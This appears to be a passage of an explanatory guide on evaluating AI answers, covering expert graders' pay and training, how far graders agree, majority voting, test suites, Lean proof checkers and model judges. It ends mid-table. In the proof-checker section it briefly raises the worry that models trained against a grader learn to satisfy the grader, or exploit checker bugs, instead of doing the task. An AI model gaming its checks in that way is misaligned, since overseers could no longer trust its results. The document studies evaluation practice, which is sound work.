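Experts need time and training to judge carefully. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union Communications Workers of America and the non-profit TechEquity, surveyed 160 AI data workers in the United States. Their median pay was $15 an hour, so most were probably general raters rather than highly paid specialists. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained to do. Among those who had an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

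Two thirds of the workers surveyed spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for waiting. This gives them a strong reason to finish each task as fast as they can. The union campaigns for these workers, and the survey recorded their opinions but didn't measure how accurate their work was. Still, someone who has three minutes for a ten-minute task will probably judge an AI's output by how plausible it sounds, much as an unsure user does.

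Better-paid professionals can face some of the same problems. For a feature in The Verge, summarised by Longreads, the journalist Josh Dzieza spoke with dozens of people who had trained AI for companies such as Mercor. A Chinese version of the feature follows a writer called Katya, a pseudonym, who had lost her previous work to AI. She agreed to a background check, installed monitoring software on her computer and joined several hundred people writing questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. She liked the work and thought it paid well, but the project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a manager announced that it was over.

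Mercor then offered Katya a job evaluating chatbot conversations. The offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting scheduled for 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Afraid that this project would disappear too, she worked until she had to sleep. Nobody measured how accurate her grading was by the end of the night, but a company that wants careful grading should avoid giving people a reason to work until they have to sleep.

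Sudden cancellations also happen on a larger scale. Business Insider reported that Mercor told thousands of contractors in November 2025 that a large project for Meta was ending. Some said they then received offers of similar work for less pay.

High turnover among experts makes evaluation scores harder to compare over time. If the medicine company replaced its pharmacists in March and the new ones were stricter, the assistant's score would fall even if its answers hadn't changed. To tell whether the grading or the answers had changed, the company would have to keep some of the old pharmacists or have the new ones regrade some of February's answers. OpenAI gave GDPval's experts a reason to stay by training those who consistently wrote good tasks to review other people's, and promoting the best of them to lead reviewers.

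### Why the right people are hard to recruit

Some specialities have few practitioners, however much a company pays. If the medicine assistant gets many questions about children with epilepsy, a general pharmacist may not know enough to grade the answers, and the few people who specialise in childhood epilepsy are busy treating patients. AI developers also compete for the same experts. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that demand for lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to grade AI answers has driven up sales at the companies that supply them.

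Thousands of contractors are losing their work, but a surplus of people who can judge whether a chatbot followed instructions doesn't make it easier to find a specialist in childhood epilepsy. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, so the supply of professionals is growing, though not necessarily in the fields a particular company needs.

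The terms of the work also affect who applies. Mercor advertises generalist work at 10 to 20 hours a week, with an immediate start preferred, and can end the project early. A pharmacist with a full-time job and a family may not be able to accept those terms. Bianet describes a workforce that includes people facing layoffs, underemployed writers, recent graduates who can't find jobs, and full-time workers doing a second job at night. Many of them may be excellent graders, but a company that needs experienced practitioners would probably do better to offer two fixed hours a week for a year.

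Employment contracts can prevent other experts from taking this work. A hospital may require its pharmacists to get permission for outside work, or forbid them to advise its suppliers. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because the most realistic test questions often come from real cases. Katya accepted monitoring software, but it would be unacceptable on a computer that also holds patients' records.

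Pay of $100 an hour or more for work at home also gives people a reason to invent qualifications. It is unclear how often they succeed. Companies can fairly easily prevent this with pharmacists by checking the register and confirming on video that the applicant is the person listed. Copywriters and most financial analysts have no such register, so companies have to call former employers or rely on a trial. A qualified person can also pass the trial and then hand the work to someone else. Mixing a few answers with known errors into each month's work would help catch this.

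### When an expert asks an AI

An expert working alone at home can paste the question into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The company then pays $25 for a chatbot's answer it could have bought for a few cents, and may never find out. It's uncertain how many experts do this, but the temptation grows as chatbots improve and time limits get shorter.

Copied verdicts can do more harm than wasting money, because they make graders look reliable. Suppose two pharmacists grade 400 answers, 80 of which are wrong. If each accepts 10% of the wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, they will both accept the same wrong answer only about once. If both instead copy their verdicts from a chatbot that accepts 30% of wrong answers, they will accept the same 24 wrong answers. They will also agree on all 400, so a company that used agreement to check quality would consider them its best graders.

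If the chatbot resembles the model behind the assistant, it may overlook the same errors. Asking graders for written reasons offers little protection, since a chatbot can write those too. The company could plant errors that it knows popular chatbots miss, so that a grader who copies from one is likely to miss them too. It could also hold some grading sessions on a video call. It should tell its pharmacists which tools they may use rather than ban all software, because their verdicts would be worse if they couldn't look up drug interactions in a database.

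### Keeping up with AI-written code

At software companies, AI output can grow faster than the number of people qualified to check it. Developers submit changes to a program as *pull requests*, which a colleague traditionally reviews before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a company that decided in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. By April 2026, that number had roughly doubled.

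| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The first two rows show growth relative to early 2025. Together with the percentages, they imply that the number of pull requests no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the company handled the rest with quick approvals and automation.

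He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. But this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet and code that works but will be hard to maintain. A medicine company would miss errors in a similar way if it judged its pharmacists' work by the number of complaints, because patients who accept a wrong answer don't complain.

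*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined how often humans reviewed pull requests in open-source AI research projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Humans reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and this hardly changed between early 2024 and mid-2026. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. Accounts that went on to run fleets of AI agents had a rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so their owners already relied less on review than other developers did. Their rate later fell below 30%.

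## How far experts agree and how to combine their verdicts

Even carefully chosen and trained pharmacists make mistakes and disagree with one another. The experts who graded GDPval agreed only about 71% of the time. An expert's verdict is therefore evidence about whether an answer is right, and that evidence is weaker the more often the expert errs.

Suppose a pharmacist gives the right verdict 85% of the time, on correct and wrong answers alike. The pharmacist grades 400 of the medicine assistant's answers, of which 320 are correct and 80 are wrong. The pharmacist rejects 68 of the wrong answers but also 48 of the correct ones, so only 59% of the rejected answers are wrong. The company would report that 71% of answers are correct when 80% are. If a second pharmacist with the same error rate independently also rejects an answer, the chance that it is wrong rises to 89%.

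### What HealthBench's physicians disagreed about

In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, an AI answers the user's final message and a grader checks the answer against criteria written by physicians. Answers earn points for desirable content and lose them for errors and safety risks, as Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) explain in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation. The score is the total divided by the most points an answer could earn, so an answer that gains 7 points and loses 4 out of a possible 12 scores 25%.

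OpenAI also had physicians grade AI answers against 34 general criteria, which gave it a standard for checking its model judge. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion. Exactly two physicians graded 94% of the cases. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked the criterion as met in 77% of their verdicts, so they would agree by chance on about 65% of cases, which makes Cohen's kappa roughly 0.36.

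Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the sources of variation in the verdicts. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8%.

That last figure includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers, such as when two physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't. A rough calculation separates the two. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the total variance is 0.18, and a disagreement rate of 22.5% implies a variance of about 0.11 between verdicts on the same case. Disagreement over the same answer therefore makes up about 60% of the total variance, and differences between answers that physicians agree on make up a little over 20%.

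Few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Replacing harsh graders would therefore barely reduce disagreement, though it could still change the assistant's score. The 2.4% means that a typical physician's share of "met" verdicts differs from the average by six or seven percentage points. Grading more answers doesn't average out a grader's harshness or leniency, so a company with only a few pharmacists should have them all grade some of the same answers and compare how many each rejects.

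Missing information made a bigger difference to disagreement. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

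These labels explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, so they are a poor guide to which cases will split physicians. Even when information was missing, physicians agreed on 72% of cases. But if supplying that information cut disagreement in those cases to 13.2%, disagreement across all three groups would fall from about 19% to 13%.

That estimate is optimistic. Physicians disagreed most, at 30.0%, on criteria about whether the AI had asked for missing context. Some may have disagreed about whether the AI needed to ask, and supplying the context would remove that question from the test without resolving their disagreement.

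For the medicine assistant, giving the pharmacists more context is easy enough to try. If a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe without mentioning any illnesses, one pharmacist may picture a healthy adult and another an elderly patient with poor kidneys. The company can show both pharmacists all the patient information the assistant had and tell them what to assume about the rest.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormal cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. The company could check its pharmacists' consistency by slipping some of the answers they graded last month into this month's work.

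### Agreeing on the better answer but not on the errors

Hannover Medical School in Germany has a drug information centre that answers doctors' questions about medicines. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues put 70 of these questions to ChatGPT 3.5, the free version in 2023. Three doctors then compared the chatbot's answers with the centre's and noted which contained factual errors.

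| Evaluator's experience | Chatbot answers flagged | Centre's answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 45.7% | 5.7% |
| 4 years | 32.9% | 7.1% |
| 23 years | 55.7% | 17.1% |

All three doctors preferred the centre's answer to at least 97% of the questions. They agreed much less on whether an answer contained errors. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but allows more than two evaluators, was 0.94 for the preferences and 0.49 for the errors. A company that relied on the doctor with four years' experience would have concluded that 67% of the chatbot's answers were free of errors, while one that relied on the most experienced doctor would have concluded that 44% were.

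The study had only one doctor at each level of experience, so it can't show how experience affects grading. The three evaluators also co-wrote the paper, and they recognised the chatbot's answers almost every time. Their comments show that they sometimes counted omissions as errors. The most experienced doctor may have known more or defined errors more strictly, and nobody checked which flags were right. Some errors were beyond dispute, though, such as the chatbot's description of Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller.

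Comparing large groups reduces the influence of any one person's habits. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two groups of physicians graded 11 models' answers to 250 of the cases, which gave 82,500 pairs of verdicts. The first group had 90 physicians, including 80 residents, who are still in specialist training. The second had 45 physicians, nearly all of them attending physicians, who have completed that training.

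Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with *macro-F1*. The F1 for "met" is twice the number of criteria that both groups marked as met, divided by the sum of the two groups' "met" totals. Macro-F1 is the average of this and the same figure for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

The average over the 11 models was 0.772, which here means that the groups disagreed on a little over a fifth of the verdicts. Their totals were much closer, with one group marking 51.0% of the criteria as met and the other 54.3%, because opposite disagreements cancelled out. Agreement was similar in Japan, where two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items in the benchmark by Hisada and colleagues (kappa = 0.51).

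In ClinConsensus, agreement (macro-F1) ranged from 0.706 for answers from Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for those from DeepSeek V3.2. Different numbers of people graded each model's answers, which may explain part of the gap. But the cases with low agreement often involved plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a medicine. A rubric that requires a warning for people with kidney disease should therefore specify whether a general "check with your doctor if you have other conditions" is enough.

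Measuring agreement takes a fair number of shared cases. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that explain hospital discharge instructions, had physicians rate the same 20 conversations. The 95% interval for the correlation between their rankings ran from −0.09 to 0.49, so the physicians might not have agreed at all about which conversations were better. If two pharmacists agree on 80% of 20 answers, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, compared with about 4 if they agree on 80% of 400 answers.

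### The arithmetic of panels

If each of three graders is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.85, this is 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939, so the majority is right 93.9% of the time. On the 400 answers, mistaken verdicts fall from 60 to about 24. The panel rejects about 95 answers, of which 75 (79%) are really wrong, compared with 59% of the answers a single pharmacist rejects.

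The company needs a third pharmacist's verdict only when the first two disagree, because otherwise the third can't change the result. Two pharmacists who are each right 85% of the time disagree on 25.5% of answers, which is 102 out of 400. The company therefore needs 902 verdicts instead of 1,200. At $25 per verdict, that costs $22,550 instead of $30,000.

Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this procedure with physicians who were answering exam questions. Physicians working alone were right on 73.3% of 30 questions. Another 60 questions each went to two physicians, who disagreed on 19. A third physician who hadn't seen the first two answers settled those, and 91.7% of the final answers were right. For independent physicians who are right 73.3% of the time, the formula predicts only 82%. The two sets were small and contained different questions,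 so part of the improvement may be luck.

The formula fails when graders make the same mistakes, because a vote can't correct an error they all share. In the next table, each grader's accuracy stays at 85%, but all the graders are wrong together on a certain share of the answers. Their mistakes on the other answers are independent.

| Answers that every grader gets wrong | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
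|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 97.3% |
| 5% | 92.1% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| 15% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

If graders share errors on 10% of answers, adding two more people to a panel of three improves the result by less than one percentage point. Shared errors also raise the agreement rate, as verdicts copied from a chatbot do, so high agreement does not reveal the problem. Two graders who make independent mistakes agree on 74.5% of answers, while two who share errors on 10% agree on 90.6%. A company would do better to recruit pharmacists with different training and workplaces than to add more people from the same hospital.

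Majority voting can catch fewer errors than a single grader does if each grader misses most of them. A pharmacist who accepts every correct answer and catches only a quarter of the wrong ones is also right 85% of the time, because most of the assistant's answers are correct. If three such pharmacists vote, the majority catches only 16% of the wrong answers. If a single rejection is enough to send an answer for review, the three catch 58%.

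This problem can be severe in long answers. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students and AI researchers looked for errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. The annotators unanimously marked an error in only six of the 1,741 sections that made factual claims. Medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed the sections on which annotators disagreed, along with others that GPT-5 had flagged. Individual annotators had caught only about a fifth of the errors that these reviewers confirmed.

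The comparison is somewhat unfair to the annotators, because the adjudicators sometimes counted missing information and faulty references as errors, and the annotators' instructions had largely excluded these. But if each person catches a fifth of the errors, a majority vote would find only about a tenth of them. For errors that most people miss, the company should investigate every objection instead of counting votes.

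### Voting, discussion or a third opinion

Majority voting is simple and keeps the verdicts independent. However, it assumes that all annotators are equally skilled and make random errors, as *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) points out. If only the most experienced of three pharmacists knows about a dangerous drug interaction, the other two will outvote that pharmacist. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026) reduces this risk by collecting comments as well as votes. Three experts vote on each proposed criterion, two votes are enough to keep it, and the developers use the experts' comments to revise the criteria that remain.

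In a discussion, the person who noticed the interaction can explain it to the others. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared voting with discussion for grading photographs of the retina, which can show eye damage caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists first graded the photographs alone, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Alone, each specialist had caught 74.4% to 82.1% of the cases that the consensus classified as moderate or worse. A majority vote of their initial grades caught 88.1%, and the specialists identified the other 11.9% only through discussion.

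These figures are bound to favour discussion, because its outcome served as the correct answer. Still, the specialists found specific causes of error, such as dust on the lens that looked like damage to the eye. They also discovered that some of them were using a different definition of a related condition. A vote would have hidden that misunderstanding, but discussion let them correct it in every photograph it affected.

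The method of combining experts' verdicts doesn't always matter. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020) compared a consensus between two pathologists with a majority vote that included a third. The two methods' counts of dividing cells differed by only 0.22%, and programs trained on the two sets of labels performed equally well. Discussion probably helps more when experts disagree about definitions than when one of them has overlooked a cell.

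A discussion can also let a confident or senior person override a colleague who was right. Holding the discussion in writing is one way to reduce this pressure. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), two specialists graded each photograph independently, then took turns revising their grades after reading each other's grades and comments. If they still disagreed after each had graded the photograph three times, a senior specialist decided independently.

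A third opinion gives the company a decision without a meeting, but the third person can also be wrong. Cecil and Freedman had two adjudicators judge some of the disputed sections. Two medical experts agreed on 81% of the sections they both judged, and two fact-checkers agreed on 67%. Medical experts said in 12% of their judgements that they needed more research. They also read the earlier comments before giving a final verdict, and some who had first seen no error then reported one. The comments may have pointed out real errors or persuaded them of false ones.

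The third pharmacist should therefore give a verdict before reading the other two verdicts. Third opinions on the 102 disputed answers would cost $2,550. If the first two pharmacists instead discussed each of these answers for ten minutes, their time would cost $3,400. The company could use third opinions routinely and hold a discussion when the same kind of disagreement recurs, since that suggests the rubric is unclear.

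It also helps to record how much each disagreement matters. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior blood specialist settled disagreements between annotators and noted whether each would have changed a clinical decision. A disagreement between two pharmacists about a dose needs more attention than one about whether an answer is too long.

### When to show experts a machine's opinion

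A company could save time by showing pharmacists a model judge's verdict and asking them to correct it. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) tested how well experts notice mistakes in the scores from *EduPanel*, a model judge that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos by themselves. They then saw the judge's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the judge's scores by at least two points. They warned participants that the judge could be wrong, but not that some errors were deliberate.

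The experts objected to the 26 planted errors 44% of the time, and to correct scores 10% of the time. Larger errors were easier to spot, but the experts still objected to only 55% of four-point errors, the largest possible on a five-point scale.

The experts rarely adopted the machine's planted errors, even when they didn't object to them. They revised 21% of their ratings where the machine's score was a planted error, and only about a sixth of those revisions moved toward the error. Recording their own ratings first probably protected them, but the study can't confirm this because no group saw the machine's scores before rating.

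Seeing the machine's scores seemed to help the experts when the researchers hadn't altered those scores. The experts' average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. But the researcher who set that reference had also read the machine's comments, and the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when the reference came from the experts' own first ratings. The experts might also have improved without the machine, just by reviewing their ratings of the videos.

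The machine also detected an error in a video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The video placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, so taking a majority vote would not have revealed the error. One expert commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge the explanation.

A machine's opinion is therefore worth showing to pharmacists, but only after they have recorded their own verdict and reason. If the machine disagrees, they can look again and revise. The company should keep both verdicts and use the first to measure agreement. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after the experts had seen the machine's scores. Some of that increase may reflect better judgement, but the experts may also have agreed more because the same scores influenced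 them all.

### Noise to average out or information to report

If experts disagree because some of them made mistakes, the company should combine verdicts until the mistakes cancel out. But experts may also disagree because more than one verdict is defensible. In that case, a single "correct" or "wrong" hides a disagreement that the company and its users should know about.

*AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether an AI can tell how urgently someone needs medical care, uses agreement among physicians to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. For clear cases, it checks whether the AI chose the right level of urgency, and for ambiguous ones, how well the AI's judgements reflect the physicians' uncertainty.

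The HealthBench results give some support to each view. Physicians disagreed no more on conversations with genuine medical uncertainty than on others, which suggests that they don't disagree mainly because medicine has no settled answer. But they disagreed twice as much when context was missing, so a split verdict can be a sign that the question was poorly specified. Physicians also tended to split on answers of middling quality. This is partly true by definition, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of physicians who approved, but a weaker pattern remained when they left the case in question out of that measure.

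The medicine company can test which explanation fits its pharmacists' disagreements. In the example with independent mistakes, the first two pharmacists both accept 233 of the 400 answers, both reject 65 and split on 102. If the splits are only noise, about 80% of those 102 answers are correct, as in the whole sample, and two new pharmacists would disagree on about a quarter of them. If the answers are borderline, the new pair would disagree on up to half. Regrading 50 of the split answers would cost $2,500 and should be enough to tell these two extremes apart.

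If the disagreements are noise, a third opinion is a reasonable way to settle them. The company would then report 305 correct answers, or 76%. That is below the true 80% because mistaken verdicts lower the figure when most answers are correct. The company should also keep the individual verdicts, which *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* recommends publishing alongside the final ones.

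If new pharmacists keep disagreeing about the same answers, the company should look at what those answers have in common. The cause may be a vague rubric line or missing details about the patient. If pharmacists still disagree after the company fixes these problems, for instance about whether a particular patient should take ibuprofen with a blood pressure tablet, a plain yes or no from the assistant is probably too confident.

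## Setting up an automated grader

Having two pharmacists grade all 10,000 answers would cost the medicine company $500,000 a month, so most answers will go ungraded unless a program can grade them. The table lists six kinds of automated grader, from strictest to loosest.

| Grader | Accepts an output if | What people have to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | It is identical to the reference answer | A reference answer for each question |
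| Test suite | It passes every test | The tests |
| Proof checker | Every step follows from the rules of logic | A formal statement of the theorem |
| Model judge with a reference answer | It means the same as the reference answer | A reference answer for each question |
| Model judge with a rubric | It meets the criteria | The rubric |
| Model judge with neither | The judge considers it correct | Only the grading instruction |

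### Exact match

An exact match compares two pieces of text character by character. If the reference answer to the paracetamol question is "4 pm", the program rejects "16:00" and "four o'clock". A looser version searches the answer for "4 pm", but it also accepts "You don't have to wait until 4 pm". The company can avoid most of these errors by making the assistant end its answer with the time in a fixed format and having the program check only that time.

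In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In a preparatory test on 101 cases, the models had to name the parties that had joined each dispute. The researchers first required an exact match, so small differences in a party's name counted as errors. They switched to comparing the number of parties on each side, which accepts wrong names as long as the number is right.

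For the multiple-choice questions, the grading program took the first standalone a, b or c in a model's output as the model's answer. One model, Bielik, almost always added a justification. Since *a* is also a Polish word meaning "and" or "but", the program could have mistaken a conjunction for an answer.

### Test suites

The best-known test of AI models that fix software is SWE-bench Verified, which the research organisation Epoch AI describes as 500 real bug fixes from 12 popular Python projects. A model changes the code, and a test suite checks whether it has fixed the bug.

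METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted months or years earlier. They didn't know which changes came from an AI.

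The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though these were already in their projects. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scores 50%. After the adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers, compared with 35 points before it. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even allowing for their strictness with human work.

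The tests rarely rejected valid fixes. The remaining 31 changes, which covered 27 bugs, had failed the tests, and the maintainers found a valid fix among them for only one bug.

Some of the changes that maintainers rejected didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests ideally would have caught. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to measure. The models also had only one attempt, while human developers usually get comments and revise. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The 24 points are therefore a poor estimate of how today's models would do. They are still good evidence that code can pass the tests without being good enough to use.

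Tests can also contain mistakes. Suppose the medicine assistant writes a schedule of two paracetamol tablets every four hours from noon on Monday to noon on Tuesday. The limit is eight tablets in 24 hours. A program that adds up the tablets for each calendar day finds six on Monday and eight on Tuesday, so it accepts the schedule. But the patient would take 12 tablets in the first 24 hours. The test should check every 24-hour period instead of each calendar day.

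### Proof checkers

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking because there are so many steps. In Lean, a widely used system for such proofs, a small program called the *kernel* has to accept every step. Readers then don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, which is useful when the writer is an AI.

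On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked it in less than 28 minutes.

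The people who develop and use Lean certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they had confirmed:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
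3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two separate programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Programs did the last three checks, but people must do the first, because no program can determine what mathematicians meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for natural numbers looks right to most readers but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

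That slip would do little harm, since Lean would reject any proof of a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than people assume is more dangerous. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about 290 of the results came with Lean code. Xena reports that for around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but readers could easily assume so from the phrase "checked in Lean". One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

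Confirming the statement can also take a lot of work. For the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system recently proved in Lean, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines. In a post about the proof, the writer reported not having met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

Checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs that people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models had become good at looking for them. Models trained or tested against a grader may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task, and some Lean users wondered whether an AI would exploit a bug to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an AI do this without being asked, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.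 Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

Even a certain verdict doesn't explain why a result is correct. Mathematicians knew that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was true before they could follow why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), by a mathematician who ran his own checks, also offers a guide for human readers. Its second draft, from 22 November, had 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove.

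The medicine company can't use a proof checker, because nobody knows how to write "this is safe for the patient" as a formal statement. For most of its answers, it has to choose between a pharmacist and a model judge.

### Three ways to instruct a model judge

A model judge receives a written instruction with every output it grades. For the medicine assistant, the common part could read:

> Decide whether the assistant's answer to the patient's question is correct and safe to follow. Give no credit for length, good writing or a confident tone. State your reason in one or two sentences, then write CORRECT, WRONG or UNKNOWN. Write UNKNOWN if you lack the information to decide.

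The company adds the question and the answer below this text. The third option follows *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), which recommends letting a judge return "Unknown" so that it makes up fewer verdicts. A pharmacist can then look at the answers marked "Unknown".

What else the company adds depends on the kind of judge:

| Model judge | Additional text | What the judge has to know |
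|---|---|---|
| With a reference answer | "A pharmacist has approved this answer: *Take one or two tablets at 4 pm or later, and no more than eight in 24 hours.* Accept any answer that means the same." | Whether two texts mean the same |
| With a rubric | "Instead of one verdict, mark each line MET, NOT MET or UNKNOWN. (1) The earliest time for the next dose is 4 pm. (2) The doses add up to no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. (3) The answer warns that some cold and flu remedies contain paracetamol." | Whether the answer does what each line says |
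| With neither | "Use your own knowledge of medicines." | The right answer |

Suppose the assistant tells the patient to take two tablets at 4 pm, 8 pm and midnight, and to have a hot drink for colds in between. With the two tablets taken at noon, that makes eight tablets, but many such drinks contain the same drug and would take the patient over the limit. A judge with the reference answer may well accept this response, because the times and the number of tablets are right. A judge with the rubric should mark the third line as not met, so a pharmacist knows where to look. A judge with neither has to notice the danger without help.

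A reference answer makes the grader's task much easier. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) had 54 models grade 1,994 AI answers against reference answers, and three trained annotators graded the same answers. The annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.80. Of the 54 models, 27 agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed among themselves, and some of these models were fairly small.

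Mixtral 8x22B, a model from 2024, was one of the best judges, with a kappa of 0.81. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, it came last out of 21 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, with a kappa of 0.27. The judges had no reference answers on JudgeBench, so they had to work out for themselves which answer was correct. The two tests differ in other ways, but this is probably the main reason for the gap. A weak model can often recognise that two answers mean the same thing even if it couldn't have answered the question.

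Newer models do much better without help. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o, from May 2024, picked the correct answer 67% of the time (kappa = 0.31, with guessing at about 50%), while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, picked it 96% of the time (kappa = 0.88). Current judges may do even better, since Norman and colleagues switched off the written reasoning of several other models to make the comparison fair, and developers have released stronger models since.

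Newer models have improved much less at judging which answer people prefer than at judging which answer is correct. On MT-Bench, where the verdicts come from human preferences, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.45 and GPT-5.4, released almost two years later, had 0.46. On JudgeBench, the same two models scored 0.31 and 0.61. Knowing more mathematics helps a judge find the correct solution, but not guess which of two decent answers a particular person liked. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a company choosing a judge should look at results on tasks like its own.

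### The Polish procurement exam

A rubric and a reference answer don't always make a weak automated grader reliable. In the written part of the Polish exam, candidates draft a decision in a dispute over a public contract. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik each wrote one, and the official examiners marked them by the usual standards. Karp and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the official criteria and the correct legal analysis and had it mark the same three texts.

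| Author of the decision | Examiners' score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
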